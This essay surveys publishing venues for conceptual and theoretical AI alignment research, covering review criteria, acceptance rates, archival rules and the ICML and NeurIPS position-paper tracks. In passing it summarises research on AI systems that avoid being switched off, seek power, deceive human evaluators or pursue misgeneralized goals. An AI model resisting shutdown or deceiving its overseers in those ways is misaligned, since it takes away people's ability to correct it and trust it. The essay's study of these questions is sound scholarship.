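# Where conceptual and theoretical alignment research can be published, and what each outlet is worth to a career

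## What non-empirical alignment work is, and how a paper becomes a credential

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and keep pursuing them as the systems grow more capable. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training or prompting a model and measuring what it does. Other alignment researchers run few experiments or none, and write papers made up of arguments, definitions, formal models or proofs. Like other academics, they depend on their publication lists, because doctoral committees, employers and funders use these lists to judge people whose work they have no time to read.

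### Conceptual and theoretical work

Conceptual alignment work is alignment research whose main product is an argument, a definition, a taxonomy or a research agenda. A recent example is *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, one that argues for a viewpoint instead of reporting new results. It separates three concepts of alignment, ties each to its own research programme, and concludes that a realistic intervention may promote alignment under one concept while working against it under another. No measurement could settle whether that is right, so a reader has to judge whether the three concepts really differ and really conflict.

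Theoretical alignment work is alignment research whose main product is a formal model or a theorem. In the off-switch game, a well-known example, a robot can take an action whose value to a person, U, is unknown to the robot and may be negative. If the robot acts at once, the person gets E[U] on average. If it shuts itself down, the person gets 0. If it waits, and the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, the person gets E[max(U, 0)] on average, which is never less than either alternative. For example, if U is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting yields an average of 1, shutting down yields 0, and waiting yields 5. So a robot that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to let the person switch it off. The proof depends on its assumptions, chiefly that the person never makes a mistake, and does not show whether real systems resemble the robot in the model.

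Suppose the authors add a toy experiment in which they simulate the robot on a small grid, vary its uncertainty and plot how often it disables the switch. The paper now contains data, but it is still theoretical work because its main product is the proof, which the plot only illustrates. A reviewer could just as easily take it for an empirical paper with a weak experiment.

People in the field draw these lines in different places. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment researchers), adamShimi split the field in two, with no separate category for theorems. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* uses "conceptual" only for research that neither experimental feedback nor formal methods can evaluate. The practical difficulty is that scientific publishing depends on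 checking work, and researchers have no agreed way to check conceptual work.

### Why conferences carry the credit

In most sciences, the papers that count are journal articles. Computer science, including machine learning, is the exception. *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity et al., 2026) cites a German Research Foundation report that found it to be the only field where conference publications play the central role. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu et al., 2025), written for the Computing Research Association (CRA), which advises American departments on such matters, also calls rigorously reviewed conferences the field's primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals".

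In CRA's 1999 memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman gave the classic three reasons why experimental computer scientists preferred conferences to journals. A conference paper reached print in about seven months, against one to two years for a journal paper. Its authors presented it in front of their peers. It was also evaluated by four or five people, compared with two or three at a journal. Patterson and his coauthors conceded that conference papers suffer from page limits and haste. They also made an exception of theorists, who had a long tradition of finishing and extending their conference papers for journals, so traditional committees could evaluate them more easily.

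Speed is a weaker argument for conferences now that researchers can post a paper online the day they finish it, yet conferences still carry the credit. History helps explain why. In *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, a history thesis based on archival sources and eight interviews with professors, Bouma-Sims (2021) found that conferences had mattered in computing from the start. They kept a small field in touch, and industrial researchers valued a talk at a national meeting more than a journal publication. Later, the proceedings (the published volumes of conference papers) offered page space that journals could not supply fast enough. By the late 1980s readers could get journals and proceedings about equally easily, but subfields whose most prestigious outlet was a conference had little reason to move. Eight interviews are thin evidence of how a whole profession thought, but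 publication counts show the outcome. When the thesis was written, about 2.5 million of the 4.9 million publications in dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, were conference papers.

ICML allows eight pages of main text. *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination* (Halpern and Parkes, 2011) describes a slower journal process, in which a paper goes through strict review over several iterations. A long argument that needs objections and repairs therefore seems better suited to a journal, though a journal paper gives a machine learning researcher less credit.

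### From submission to a line on a CV

Suppose the off-switch paper, including its toy simulation, is submitted to the main track of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the regular competition for research papers. NeurIPS is one of the field's leading general conferences, along with ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the process, and ICML's rules differ only in places. Organisers revise the rules every year, and *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, already announces changes for the next round.

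The authors upload an anonymous PDF to OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviewing. The PDF has nine pages of main text, with the proofs in an appendix. The authors also choose one of five contribution types. The off-switch paper fits "Theory", which is for papers that contribute through analyses and proofs. No type fits a purely conceptual paper as well. The nearest is "Concept & Feasibility", for high-risk, high-reward ideas with preliminary results, and if the paper doesn't match that description, the authors must pick "General". At this stage an outsider can see at most a preprint, a copy the authors post publicly before review. Both conferences allow preprints but don't let authors advertise them as under review there, so outsiders have only the authors' names to judge the paper by.

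Next, chairs can reject a paper before any reviewer reads it, which is called desk rejection. At NeurIPS the grounds include broken anonymity, excess pages and simultaneous submission to another archival venue. ICML can also reject a paper because one of its authors neglected their reviewing duties. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao mentions an assigned paper that was due for rejection because a reviewer among its authors had broken the rules on using language models. So a desk rejection is weak evidence about a paper's merit, and passing mostly shows that the submission followed the rules.

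Reviewers then bid for papers, and the organisers assign them without revealing the authors. Each reviewer writes a report and scores the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, the paper as a whole from 1 to 6, and their own confidence from 1 to 5. The scale for the overall score gives "limited evaluation" as its example of a reason to reject a technically solid paper, and reviewers could easily make that complaint about a toy simulation. NeurIPS does ask them to interpret the criteria according to the type of contribution. The theorem may get less scrutiny than an outsider would assume. Reviewers need not read supplementary material, and a confidence score of 3, "fairly confident", means that the reviewer did not check the mathematics carefully. The large number of submissions makes this worse. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), a position paper, attributes both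 reduced attention to each paper and more variable decisions to it.

An area chair, a researcher who oversees reviewing for a batch of papers, weighs the reviews of each paper and writes an overall judgement called a meta-review. The authors can reply in writing but cannot submit a revised paper, which is a problem for a conceptual paper whose argument needs rebuilding. After a discussion, the area chair reaches a decision and discusses it with a senior area chair, who then takes it to the program chairs in charge of the conference. Outsiders cannot see these exchanges while they are happening. NeurIPS tells area chairs that reviewers often treat unfashionable subjects unfairly and that not every paper needs extensive computational experiments. This guidance is the most direct protection non-empirical work has in the process, but it depends on area chairs having time to act on it.

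Once a paper is accepted, readers can see much of how it was judged. NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the meta-review and the discussion, without the reviewers' names. ICML also publishes the originally submitted version, so anyone can compare what the reviewers read with the final paper. A rejected paper leaves a public record only if its authors ask for one, and they have little reason to, so readers can learn almost nothing about how a conference judged the papers it rejected.

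The accepted paper is published in the conference's proceedings, which for ICML are part of the series *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. Databases such as dblp then list the paper under the conference's name. The paper is now a full credential, because a stranger who doesn't understand it can quickly confirm that it passed that conference's review.

A hiring committee sees a paper as one line on a CV, with its authors, title and a venue such as "NeurIPS 2026". A reader from another field takes the conference's standing on trust or looks it up in a ranking list, and still has to work out which part of the conference accepted the paper. When Tapolcai and colleagues set out to count main-track papers with Hungarian authors, they found that many people list workshop papers, demos and posters as if they were main-conference papers, and had to filter the records by hand. The word "poster"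 doesn't show which part accepted a paper, because some leading conferences present most of their fully reviewed papers as posters. Conference papers can also be a formal requirement. At the Technion in Israel, according to Tapolcai and colleagues, a doctoral candidate needs a first-author paper at a conference of the highest rank before defending a thesis.

Committees outside computing may need help judging a conference paper on a CV. In 1994 the National Research Council's *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* warned that the "paper counters" on promotion committees were likely to take a preference for conferences as a weakness. According to Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, the department still sends the college's tenure committee the statement by Amato and colleagues to explain what a conference paper is worth. No comparable document came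 with the off-switch paper, and a purely conceptual paper would need the explanation more.

### Archival and non-archival

An archival venue publishes the permanent version of record, so authors can't publish the same work elsewhere. A non-archival venue lets them present work and still publish it elsewhere. Workshops are events of a day or two attached to a conference, with lighter review. Most are non-archival, and organisers often say so. For instance, the WiML (Women in Machine Learning) symposium at ICML 2026 announced that it had no formal proceedings.

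Whether a venue is archival affects where an author can publish the work later. A researcher who presents a short argument paper at a non-archival workshop can still submit a version four times as long to NeurIPS or ICML, since both allow submissions of work already shown at such workshops. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with rolling submission and public reviews, also allows this if the workshop has stated in writing that it is non-archival.

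If the short paper appeared in conference proceedings, an expanded version is much harder to publish. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* rule out expanded versions of conference papers and any reuse of their text, figures or results. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) will consider an extended version, but its *Information for Authors* requires a cover letter that discloses the overlap and describes the differences. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML have a joint scheme that lets authors present journal papers at the conferences, but Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray, who oversee it, exclude extensions of earlier conference papers. Publishing an expanded version may be harder still outside computer science, where Halpern and Parkes observed that journals are very reluctant to take a paper once a version of it has appeared.

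Position papers follow the same rules on duplicate submission as regular papers, so publishing eight pages in the ICML proceedings can prevent an author from publishing a full-length version elsewhere. This affects conceptual researchers most, because their longer version might well suit a philosophy journal. Workshop papers avoid the problem but earn less credit. Tapolcai and colleagues left them out of their count altogether.

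### Equal papers, unequal credentials

Two alignment papers of equal quality, one reporting experiments and one making an argument, may not earn their authors equal credentials. If they don't, the difference could arise at three points in this process.

The simplest problem is rejection. ICML's 2026 criteria require every claim to be supported by "reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis." A theorem plainly qualifies, but reviewers decide whether a careful argument without one counts as theoretical analysis, and some will decide it doesn't. Researchers who expect that decision may never submit, in which case even complete rejection records would understate the problem.

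The paper may instead get in, but in a format that counts for less. ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024 and promised in that year's call to publish them in the same proceedings as regular papers. ICML's 2026 rules require their titles to begin with "Position:", so anyone who reads the CV can see which track the paper came through and discount it. The paper loses value as a credential after review, when a committee member or a ranking's rules give it less weight.

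Finally, a conceptual paper may receive full credit on acceptance and then go unread. Citations, invitations and offers of collaboration come after publication, and an author whose argument nobody takes up gets little more than a line on the CV. This neglect can be unfair, or it can just mean that few people work on the problem.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. Better review criteria would reduce refusals but would not stop a committee from discounting position papers, and a more generous ranking would not bring anyone readers. "Equal quality" is also harder to establish for arguments than for experiments. Reviewers can ask about an experiment's baselines, sample sizes and code, but they have less to check in an argument and may disagree in good faith about whether it is any good. Some of the gap in credentials, if there is one, could therefore come from uncertainty about the work's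 quality rather than prejudice against its form.

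## Conceptual and theoretical alignment papers in the main track

An alignment paper without experiments can first lose credit when it is rejected, so the instructions that conferences give reviewers matter a great deal. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR ask reviewers to judge broadly the same things: whether the paper's claims are supported, whether its result is important and new, and whether it is clear. None of the three requires experiments. They differ in how much guidance they give on judging papers without experiments, and that guidance covers proofs far more than arguments.

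### How reviewers should treat missing experiments

NeurIPS protects theory most clearly. Its 2026 guidelines for papers submitted under the "Theory" type call empirical evaluation "not a necessary component" and tell reviewers not to penalise a paper for lacking it. Reviewers should look mainly at whether the mathematics is correct. They need not verify every line, but they should check the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results. They should also consider whether the assumptions are appropriate, given the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature. The off-switch paper assumes that the person never makes a mistake, and a reviewer who knows this kind of model would probably accept that as a starting point.

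NeurIPS also treats a rigorous new definition or mathematical framework as a possible source of significance. This helps theoretical alignment work, where the hard part is often defining deference or deception precisely enough to prove theorems about them. Authors need to choose a paper's type carefully, though, because nobody can change it after submission. The off-switch paper's toy simulation, for example, only has to explore what the theorem implies if the paper is submitted under "Theory", but under "General" a reviewer could compare it with other papers' full-scale experiments and find it weak.

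Conceptual work has a narrower route, "Concept & Feasibility", which lets authors ground their claims in "some combination of empirical, analytical, and conceptual arguments". This is as close as NeurIPS comes to accepting an argument as evidence. Reviewers set a high bar for significance and originality and look for ideas that could change how researchers approach an important class of problems. They also expect strong support, whereas NeurIPS says that a workshop paper may offer partly supported ideas. The guidelines discuss how a paper's evaluations should point to its wider importance, even though some conceptual papers may have no evaluations.

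The examples that NeurIPS (2026) published to help authors choose a type strengthen that impression. For "Concept & Feasibility" it lists a paper on capsule networks, a new neural network design tested on tasks built from images of handwritten digits. It also lists a paper on stochastic variational inference, a way of fitting Bayesian models to large datasets, which included experiments too. Both papers propose a method and show on a limited scale that it works, whereas a paper that separates three concepts of alignment has no method to test.

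Some of these papers might do better under "Negative Results". NeurIPS's examples of that type include a 2017 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, which showed without empirical evaluations that a risk score cannot in general satisfy several fairness criteria at once. An alignment paper showing that two desirable properties of an AI system conflict would be similar. Its result would need to contradict a common belief, though, and it would need either rigorous proofs or conjectures backed by careful experiments.

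ICML had no such types in 2026, and reviewers filled in the same form for every main-track paper. Parts of the form suited theory well. ICML asked reviewers whether proofs were correct and rested on reasonable assumptions, and it counted removing a restrictive assumption from an earlier theorem as a form of originality. The overall score, from 1 to 6, was harder to apply to theory because it depended partly on evaluation. A 6 required "strong evaluation" and a 5 required good-to-excellent evaluation. A 4 was for a technically solid paper with a weakness such as "limited evaluation", the same example NeurIPS used, and weak evaluation was one of the reasons for a 2. ICML did not explain what evaluation means for a theorem or an argument. A sympathetic reviewer would ignore the word, but a literal-minded one would have trouble giving a conceptual or theoretical paper more than a 4. ICML also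 asked reviewers to use 3 and 4 sparingly, so a reviewer who admired an argument but wanted experiments was under some pressure to choose between full acceptance and rejection.

ICLR leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. In its 2026 guide, ICLR told reviewers to start with a paper's objective, such as drawing attention to a new problem or explaining a theoretical finding, and to judge its value accordingly. Many conceptual alignment papers aim to draw attention to a new problem. Reviewers could request only limited additional experiments to validate results already in the paper, so they could not demand an empirical section in a purely conceptual paper. Authors could also revise their papers during the discussion, which NeurIPS does not allow.

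ICLR's guide also contains a sample of a well-written negative review, and two of its complaints would be hard for a conceptual alignment paper to answer. The reviewer objected that the paper, which proposed a learning algorithm, had no experiment showing that the problem the algorithm addressed was real, and that it relied on a workshop paper whose conference version ICLR had rejected. Both are fair complaints about an algorithm. But alignment researchers often write about failures they expect in systems that nobody has built yet, and much of the work they rely on consists of preprints and forum posts. A reviewer who took this sample as a model could reject such a paper for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its argument.

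### How many papers get in

ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR each accept roughly a quarter of submissions. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reports a rate of 27.5%, with more than 2,600 papers in the main track. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 24.52%. For 2026, ICLR (2026) reported 27.4%, while ICML (2026) gave only the counts, which work out to about 26.6%.

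| Main track | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | – | over 2,600 | 27.5% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.52% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | about 26.6% |

These rates depend on how the organisers count. ICLR's total includes 5,042 withdrawn papers, many of them presumably withdrawn after discouraging reviews, and 779 that the chairs rejected for breaking rules. ICLR accepted about 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. An author who responds to bad reviews instead of withdrawing therefore has better odds than the overall rate suggests, although authors with stronger papers are also more likely to stay in.

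None of these figures shows how theoretical or conceptual papers fared. NeurIPS introduced its contribution types for 2026 and scheduled that year's acceptance decisions for 24 September. Acceptance rates by type would be the first direct measure of whether NeurIPS's protection for theory works.

Growth in submissions makes the outcome for an unusual paper less predictable. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and more than twice as many in 2025. Its program chairs said they had to recruit more first-time area chairs, and that existing reviewers were not always qualified to handle new topics. They also relied less on reviewers' bids for papers, because some people had used bidding to collude, and more on automatic matching, which they thought probably added noise too. A conceptual alignment paper has few natural reviewers, and this system makes it more likely to be assigned to people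 who have never read anything like it.

A committed area chair can correct for that. The NeurIPS chairs said they often accepted papers that an area chair had fought for against the reviewers. They also rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair pointed out serious faults that the reviewers had missed.

It became harder for area chairs to champion papers at ICLR in 2026. Midway through the discussion, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, the organizers froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the authors replied, and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. ICLR found that the overall relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, but authors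 who had won over a doubtful reviewer during the discussion now depended on the new area chair to notice.

For 2027, ICLR will allow only one submission from anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field. A paper without experiments is a risky use of that submission for a philosopher or independent researcher in this position.

### Theoretical papers that conferences accepted

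Main tracks have long accepted theoretical alignment work. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., NeurIPS 2016) models alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The robot has to learn them by watching.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows that a person who acts as if the robot weren't there may teach it poorly. In the paper's example, the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot doesn't know θ. The person first makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips, and the robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Suppose θ is 0.48, so a staple is worth 0.52. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.04, rather than a mixed pair, worth 1. The robot infers that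 the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, for a total of 47.84. If the person instead gives up 0.04 by making one of each, the robot infers that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

The paper also included a small simulation in which a robot learned from demonstrations how to move around a grid. Like the toy experiment in the off-switch paper, it illustrated a point the authors had already made with the model and the example. Reviewers could check the reasoning by hand, whatever they thought about the long-term risks of AI.

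Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues used even less data in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021. They asked whether an agent would tend to avoid being switched off whatever its goals were. Their answer rests on a counting argument. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on, which lets it choose among three others. If the rewards of the four states are independent draws from the same distribution, the best state is one of those three 75% of the time. They defined power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, and proved that in environments with suitable symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

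The proof does not establish how far the result applies to real systems. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and training rarely produces an optimal policy, a limit the authors acknowledged. NeurIPS's current guidelines would have reviewers judge such assumptions by the norms of the field, and reinforcement learning theorists routinely study optimal policies. A mathematical paper can therefore satisfy its reviewers without settling whether its model resembles a real AI system, the question that most interests alignment researchers.

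Later papers in this line had an easier start because they could extend a model that reviewers already knew. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote, Russell and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) proved that when the people giving feedback see only part of what a system does, training on that feedback can reward the system for making its performance look better than it is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and colleagues, ICML 2025) returned to the game from 2016 and proved that even a perfectly helpful assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person can observe. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues, ICML 2025) showed that a learned reward function can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy once a system optimises it.

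All three papers are recent, and their arguments rest on proofs. They cover deception and mistaken objectives, which conceptual alignment researchers also write about. They reached the main track by giving up some generality to state a claim about deception as a claim about a particular kind of game.

### Whether arguments can pass without theorems

The main track has accepted at least one well-known conceptual paper with no central theorem, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Ngo, Chan and Mindermann published at ICLR in 2024. They argued that if companies train much more capable systems the way they now train language models, those systems may learn to exploit errors in human feedback, acquire goals that carry over to situations unlike those in training, and seek power in pursuit of them. They relied on reasoning and published findings about deep learning, and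 explained each risk in terms that machine learning researchers already use. That probably made the paper easier for reviewers to assess than one that began from the philosophy of agency. A first version had been online since August 2022, nearly two years before the conference.

The timing of that acceptance also matters because the paper was submitted in 2023, before ICML opened its track for position papers. Today an organiser could reasonably direct it there. In the track's first year, ICML told authors to consider it if their work would fit better there than in the main track, and required main-track papers to contain "novel results", theoretical or empirical. NeurIPS draws the line in a similar place. One of its 2026 examples of a position paper is *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, a technical paper about the foundations of a method. NeurIPS concedes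 that it comes close to a main-track paper, but assigns it to the position-paper track because it offers a conceptual stance and no concrete algorithm. By that reasoning, most conceptual alignment papers belong outside the main track however good they are.

A paper that proposes a new definition can also fall outside the main track. *Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2011 paper by Dwork and colleagues, defines what it means to treat individuals fairly. It relies heavily on theory, but NeurIPS would place it in the Evaluations & Datasets Track. An alignment researcher who proposes a measure of honesty or deference might also have to submit there, where reviewers use a different form.

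*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, appeared in 2019 as a preprint and a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, and it has remained a preprint. This is poor evidence that reviewers would have rejected it, because authors can choose not to submit. The paper is several times the length of a conference paper, and a nine-page version would have lost most of the distinctions that made it useful. It examines what would happen if training produced a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and that objective differed from the one its developers had trained it on. Much of the vocabulary that alignment researchers now use for this problem, including "inner alignment" and "deceptive alignment", comes from the paper.

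ICML, a leading conference, did accept a paper that tested a closely related idea, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent was still competent, but it had learned to pursue the wrong goal. This was a real contribution, because until someone ran such an experiment the worry was only a plausible story. The paper's acceptance also shows that, within a research programme, the people who demonstrate a problem get a main-track paper, while those who first described it may not.

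The strength of the general pattern is uncertain. These papers are well known, while the theorems that reviewers rejected are forgotten, and there must have been many, since about three in four submissions fail. A proper test would compare acceptance rates for proofs, arguments and experiments on similar subjects. ICLR is the best place to run it because, unlike NeurIPS and ICML, it keeps all rejected submissions and their reviews public. Until someone does this, the best evidence that arguments are at a disadvantage is the wording of the guidelines, which describe in detail what makes a proof good but contain very little about what makes an argument good.

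### Theory conferences and AAAI's alignment track

Researchers whose work is formal can also submit to smaller conferences where proofs are the norm. The Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) publishes mathematical work on machine learning and does not require experiments. In 2020 it published Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, which describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among the world models it considers plausible and can hand control to a human mentor when it is unsure. The paper proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing kinds of events that have never happened before. COLT has also let authors publish a one-page abstract in the proceedings with a link to the full paper, which helps those who want to submit the full version to a journal.

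Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK) is smaller still and meets every two years. It brings together computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers, so it suits alignment work that draws on decision theory. In 2017 Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues presented *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* there, on how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. The full theory fills a preprint of more than a hundred pages, which is too long for a machine learning conference to review.

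The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) covers reasoning and learning under uncertainty, and accepts both theory and applications. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, UAI 2016) examines whether a learning agent that people sometimes interrupt will learn to avoid the interruptions. It shows that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, is already safely interruptible, and that Sarsa, another, needs only a small change. Reviewers at these conferences are used to judging proofs, so they are less likely to object that a theory paper lacks experiments. None of the three is a good fit for an argument with no formal model.

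The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the large general AI conferences, which has had a special track on AI alignment since 2025. Authors select the track during the conference's ordinary submission procedure, and accepted papers appear in the AAAI proceedings. Alignment researchers who use the track do not have to persuade reviewers that alignment is a suitable topic.

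In 2025 the track included *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, in which Garber, Subramani, Luu and colleagues dropped the original off-switch game's assumption that the person knows as much as the robot. Suppose again that an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, but now only the robot can see which. The person knows only that the average is 1, so they allow the action every time, and a robot that always waits for permission earns 1 on average. A robot that acts when the value is +10 and shuts itself down when it is −8 earns 5 on average. The robot's reason to defer in the original game therefore depends on what the person can see. Garber and colleagues also found that letting the two players communicate a little can make the robot defer less.

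That paper would have suited a theory conference too. A conceptual paper gains less from AAAI's track, because its argument must fit into about seven pages and it competes with experimental papers on the same subject.

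## Position-paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS

ICML has had a track for position papers since 2024, and NeurIPS has had one since 2025. These papers can argue for a view without a theorem or an experiment. Both conferences publish the accepted papers in their main proceedings, so the tracks seem a natural outlet for conceptual alignment work. How well they suit it depends on what the organisers accept as a position and how many papers they take, and the two conferences have differed on both.

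### ICML's test and how it changed

In its first call for position papers, ICML explained that many important contributions don't fit the usual mould of a conference paper because they discuss a trend or advocate a viewpoint. It told reviewers to judge mainly whether a paper presented "a compelling perspective that warrants greater exposure", whether or not they agreed with it. A reviewer who thinks a paper's central claim is false can therefore still recommend it if it is well argued and worth discussing, whereas in the main track they would normally recommend rejection.

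In most other respects, ICML ran the track like its main one. Position papers had the same eight-page limit, deadline and anonymous review, and ICML promised them talks and posters in the same proportion as regular papers. Reviewers had to opt in, which probably kept out some people who dislike the format. ICML asked them to check that a paper stated a position, supported it with reasoning "and evidence where appropriate", showed that the topic mattered, was likely to start a constructive discussion, was clearly written and cited the relevant literature. The phrase "where appropriate" helps conceptual authors a good deal because it lets a reviewer accept reasoning alone. ICML also listed the concerns of "the AI/AGI safety community" among its suggested topics, so it expected alignment papers from the start.

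ICML tightened the format for 2025. Titles had to begin with "Position:" and state the position, whereas in 2024 they only had to begin with "Position Paper". Authors had to repeat the position in the abstract and put it in bold in the introduction. The main body had to include a section called "Alternative Views" that answered at least one serious opposing view, and reviewers now judged that section too. If the off-switch paper became a position paper arguing that developers should build systems that are unsure what people want, it would have to answer the objection that such systems would be useless because they would keep stopping to ask. Good philosophy papers answer objections anyway, but in eight pages this leaves less room for the argument itself.

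In 2025, ICML dropped the concerns of the AI safety community from its suggested topics for position papers and added the regulation of machine learning. It also stopped promising position papers the same proportion of talks as main-track papers, though this doesn't seem to have hurt their chances of getting one. dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) lists 73 accepted position papers, 12 of them as talks, or about one in six. In 2024, the whole conference had 144 talks and more than 2,600 main-track papers.

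The 2026 changes matter more for alignment. That year ICML required a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", and discouraged both technical papers with a small persuasive element and nontechnical papers that promote unsupported opinion. It also added a "Call to Action" criterion, which requires a paper to make clear who ought to do what. In 2025 reviewers judged whether a paper's topic was important and likely to start a discussion, but in 2026 they judged the position itself by that standard. An author can therefore no longer rely on the general importance of AI risk to make up for a weak claim about it.

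The word "falsifiable" could cause trouble for conceptual papers. Suppose an author argues that sufficiently capable systems will tend to hide their aims from their developers. Experiments on current systems test this only indirectly, so a strict reviewer could call it unfalsifiable until the more capable systems exist. A claim about what "alignment" means is even harder to test by experiment, although a good counterexample can refute it. ICML did not define the word, but reviewers evidently did not think it always required an experiment, because that same year they accepted the paper that separates three concepts of alignment.

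ICML accepted 75 position papers in 2024, the track's first year, according to that year's *Fact Sheet*, and 73 the following year. In 2024 it accepted roughly 35 main-track papers for every position paper. The 2026 *Fact Sheet* has no separate figure for position papers, and neither edition includes the number submitted, so an acceptance rate can't be calculated from them.

### What counts as advocating a position

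ICML has kept one rule through every revision of its position-paper track, which is that papers describing new research without advocating a position belong in the main track. In 2026 it gave the example of a paper whose only message is that everyone should use the author's new learning algorithm. The rule makes sense for algorithms, which the main track exists to judge, but a conceptual alignment paper that doesn't advocate a position may fit neither track, because main-track reviewers may not count a distinction or an argument as a new result.

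A research agenda fits the track most easily. ICML's 2025 criteria give an argument for or against a research direction as an example of a position, so a paper arguing that alignment researchers should spend more effort on, say, detecting deception would qualify without a change of form. It would still need to explain why other directions deserve less effort.

A paper that offers a new definition is a harder case. It might define what it is for an AI system to deceive someone and show that the definition handles difficult examples better than its rivals, without advocating anything. The author could retitle it "Researchers Should Define Deception as ...", which would give it a position, an opposing view to answer and a call to action. The change is partly cosmetic, but reviewers would then judge whether the field should adopt the definition, even though the author's main achievement was finding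 it.

A taxonomy also needs a position to be eligible for these tracks. A paper that sets out four ways in which a system could defer to a person, and shows that they can occur separately, is new research without a position. It becomes eligible if the author adds that researchers should stop measuring deference as if it were one property. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* follows roughly this plan. It distinguishes alignment as reliability at assigned tasks, as good judgement in social matters and as avoidance of an AI takeover. According to the abstract published by ICML (2026), it then recommends that researchers separate alignment as an ideal from the proxies they measure in experiments, be more precise about the source and kind of a harm, and state the non-technical commitments behind their idea of alignment. The distinctions would be worth publishing without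 the recommendations, but the recommendations make it a position paper.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 preprint on trained systems that pursue objectives of their own, would have had more difficulty, because most of its claims concern what could happen. ICML says that position papers argue about "what should be done", so a strict reviewer could exclude it. In practice, ICML has not been strict. Its 2025 list includes *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* and *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, whose titles make claims about how things are. It also includes *The Right to AI* and *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, whose titles don't state a position. Reviewers seem to accept almost any thesis that someone could reasonably dispute. An author who has only a question, or who concludes that several accounts of a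 problem remain open, has no such thesis.

Theoretical papers can fail for the opposite reason. The off-switch theorem could support the position that developers should make systems uncertain about human preferences, but if most of the paper is new mathematics, ICML would regard the position as a minor persuasive element and prefer the paper in the main track. This does less harm, because the main track has clear guidance on judging proofs. Authors lose out only if they submit such a paper to the position track, because they learn of the mistake after the main track's deadline has passed.

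### The NeurIPS pilot

NeurIPS started its own track in 2025. Engelhardt and Rudin (2025) presented it in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* as a way to get researchers to discuss how their methods affect science and the world. Most of the criteria in NeurIPS's call matched ICML's, including the rule against new research without a position, but the "Alternative Views" section was optional. Authors also did not need to put "Position" in the title, according to the track's FAQ (NeurIPS, 2025). On a CV, a NeurIPS position paper looks like any other NeurIPS paper unless its author labels it, whereas ICML's required prefix identifies its position papers.

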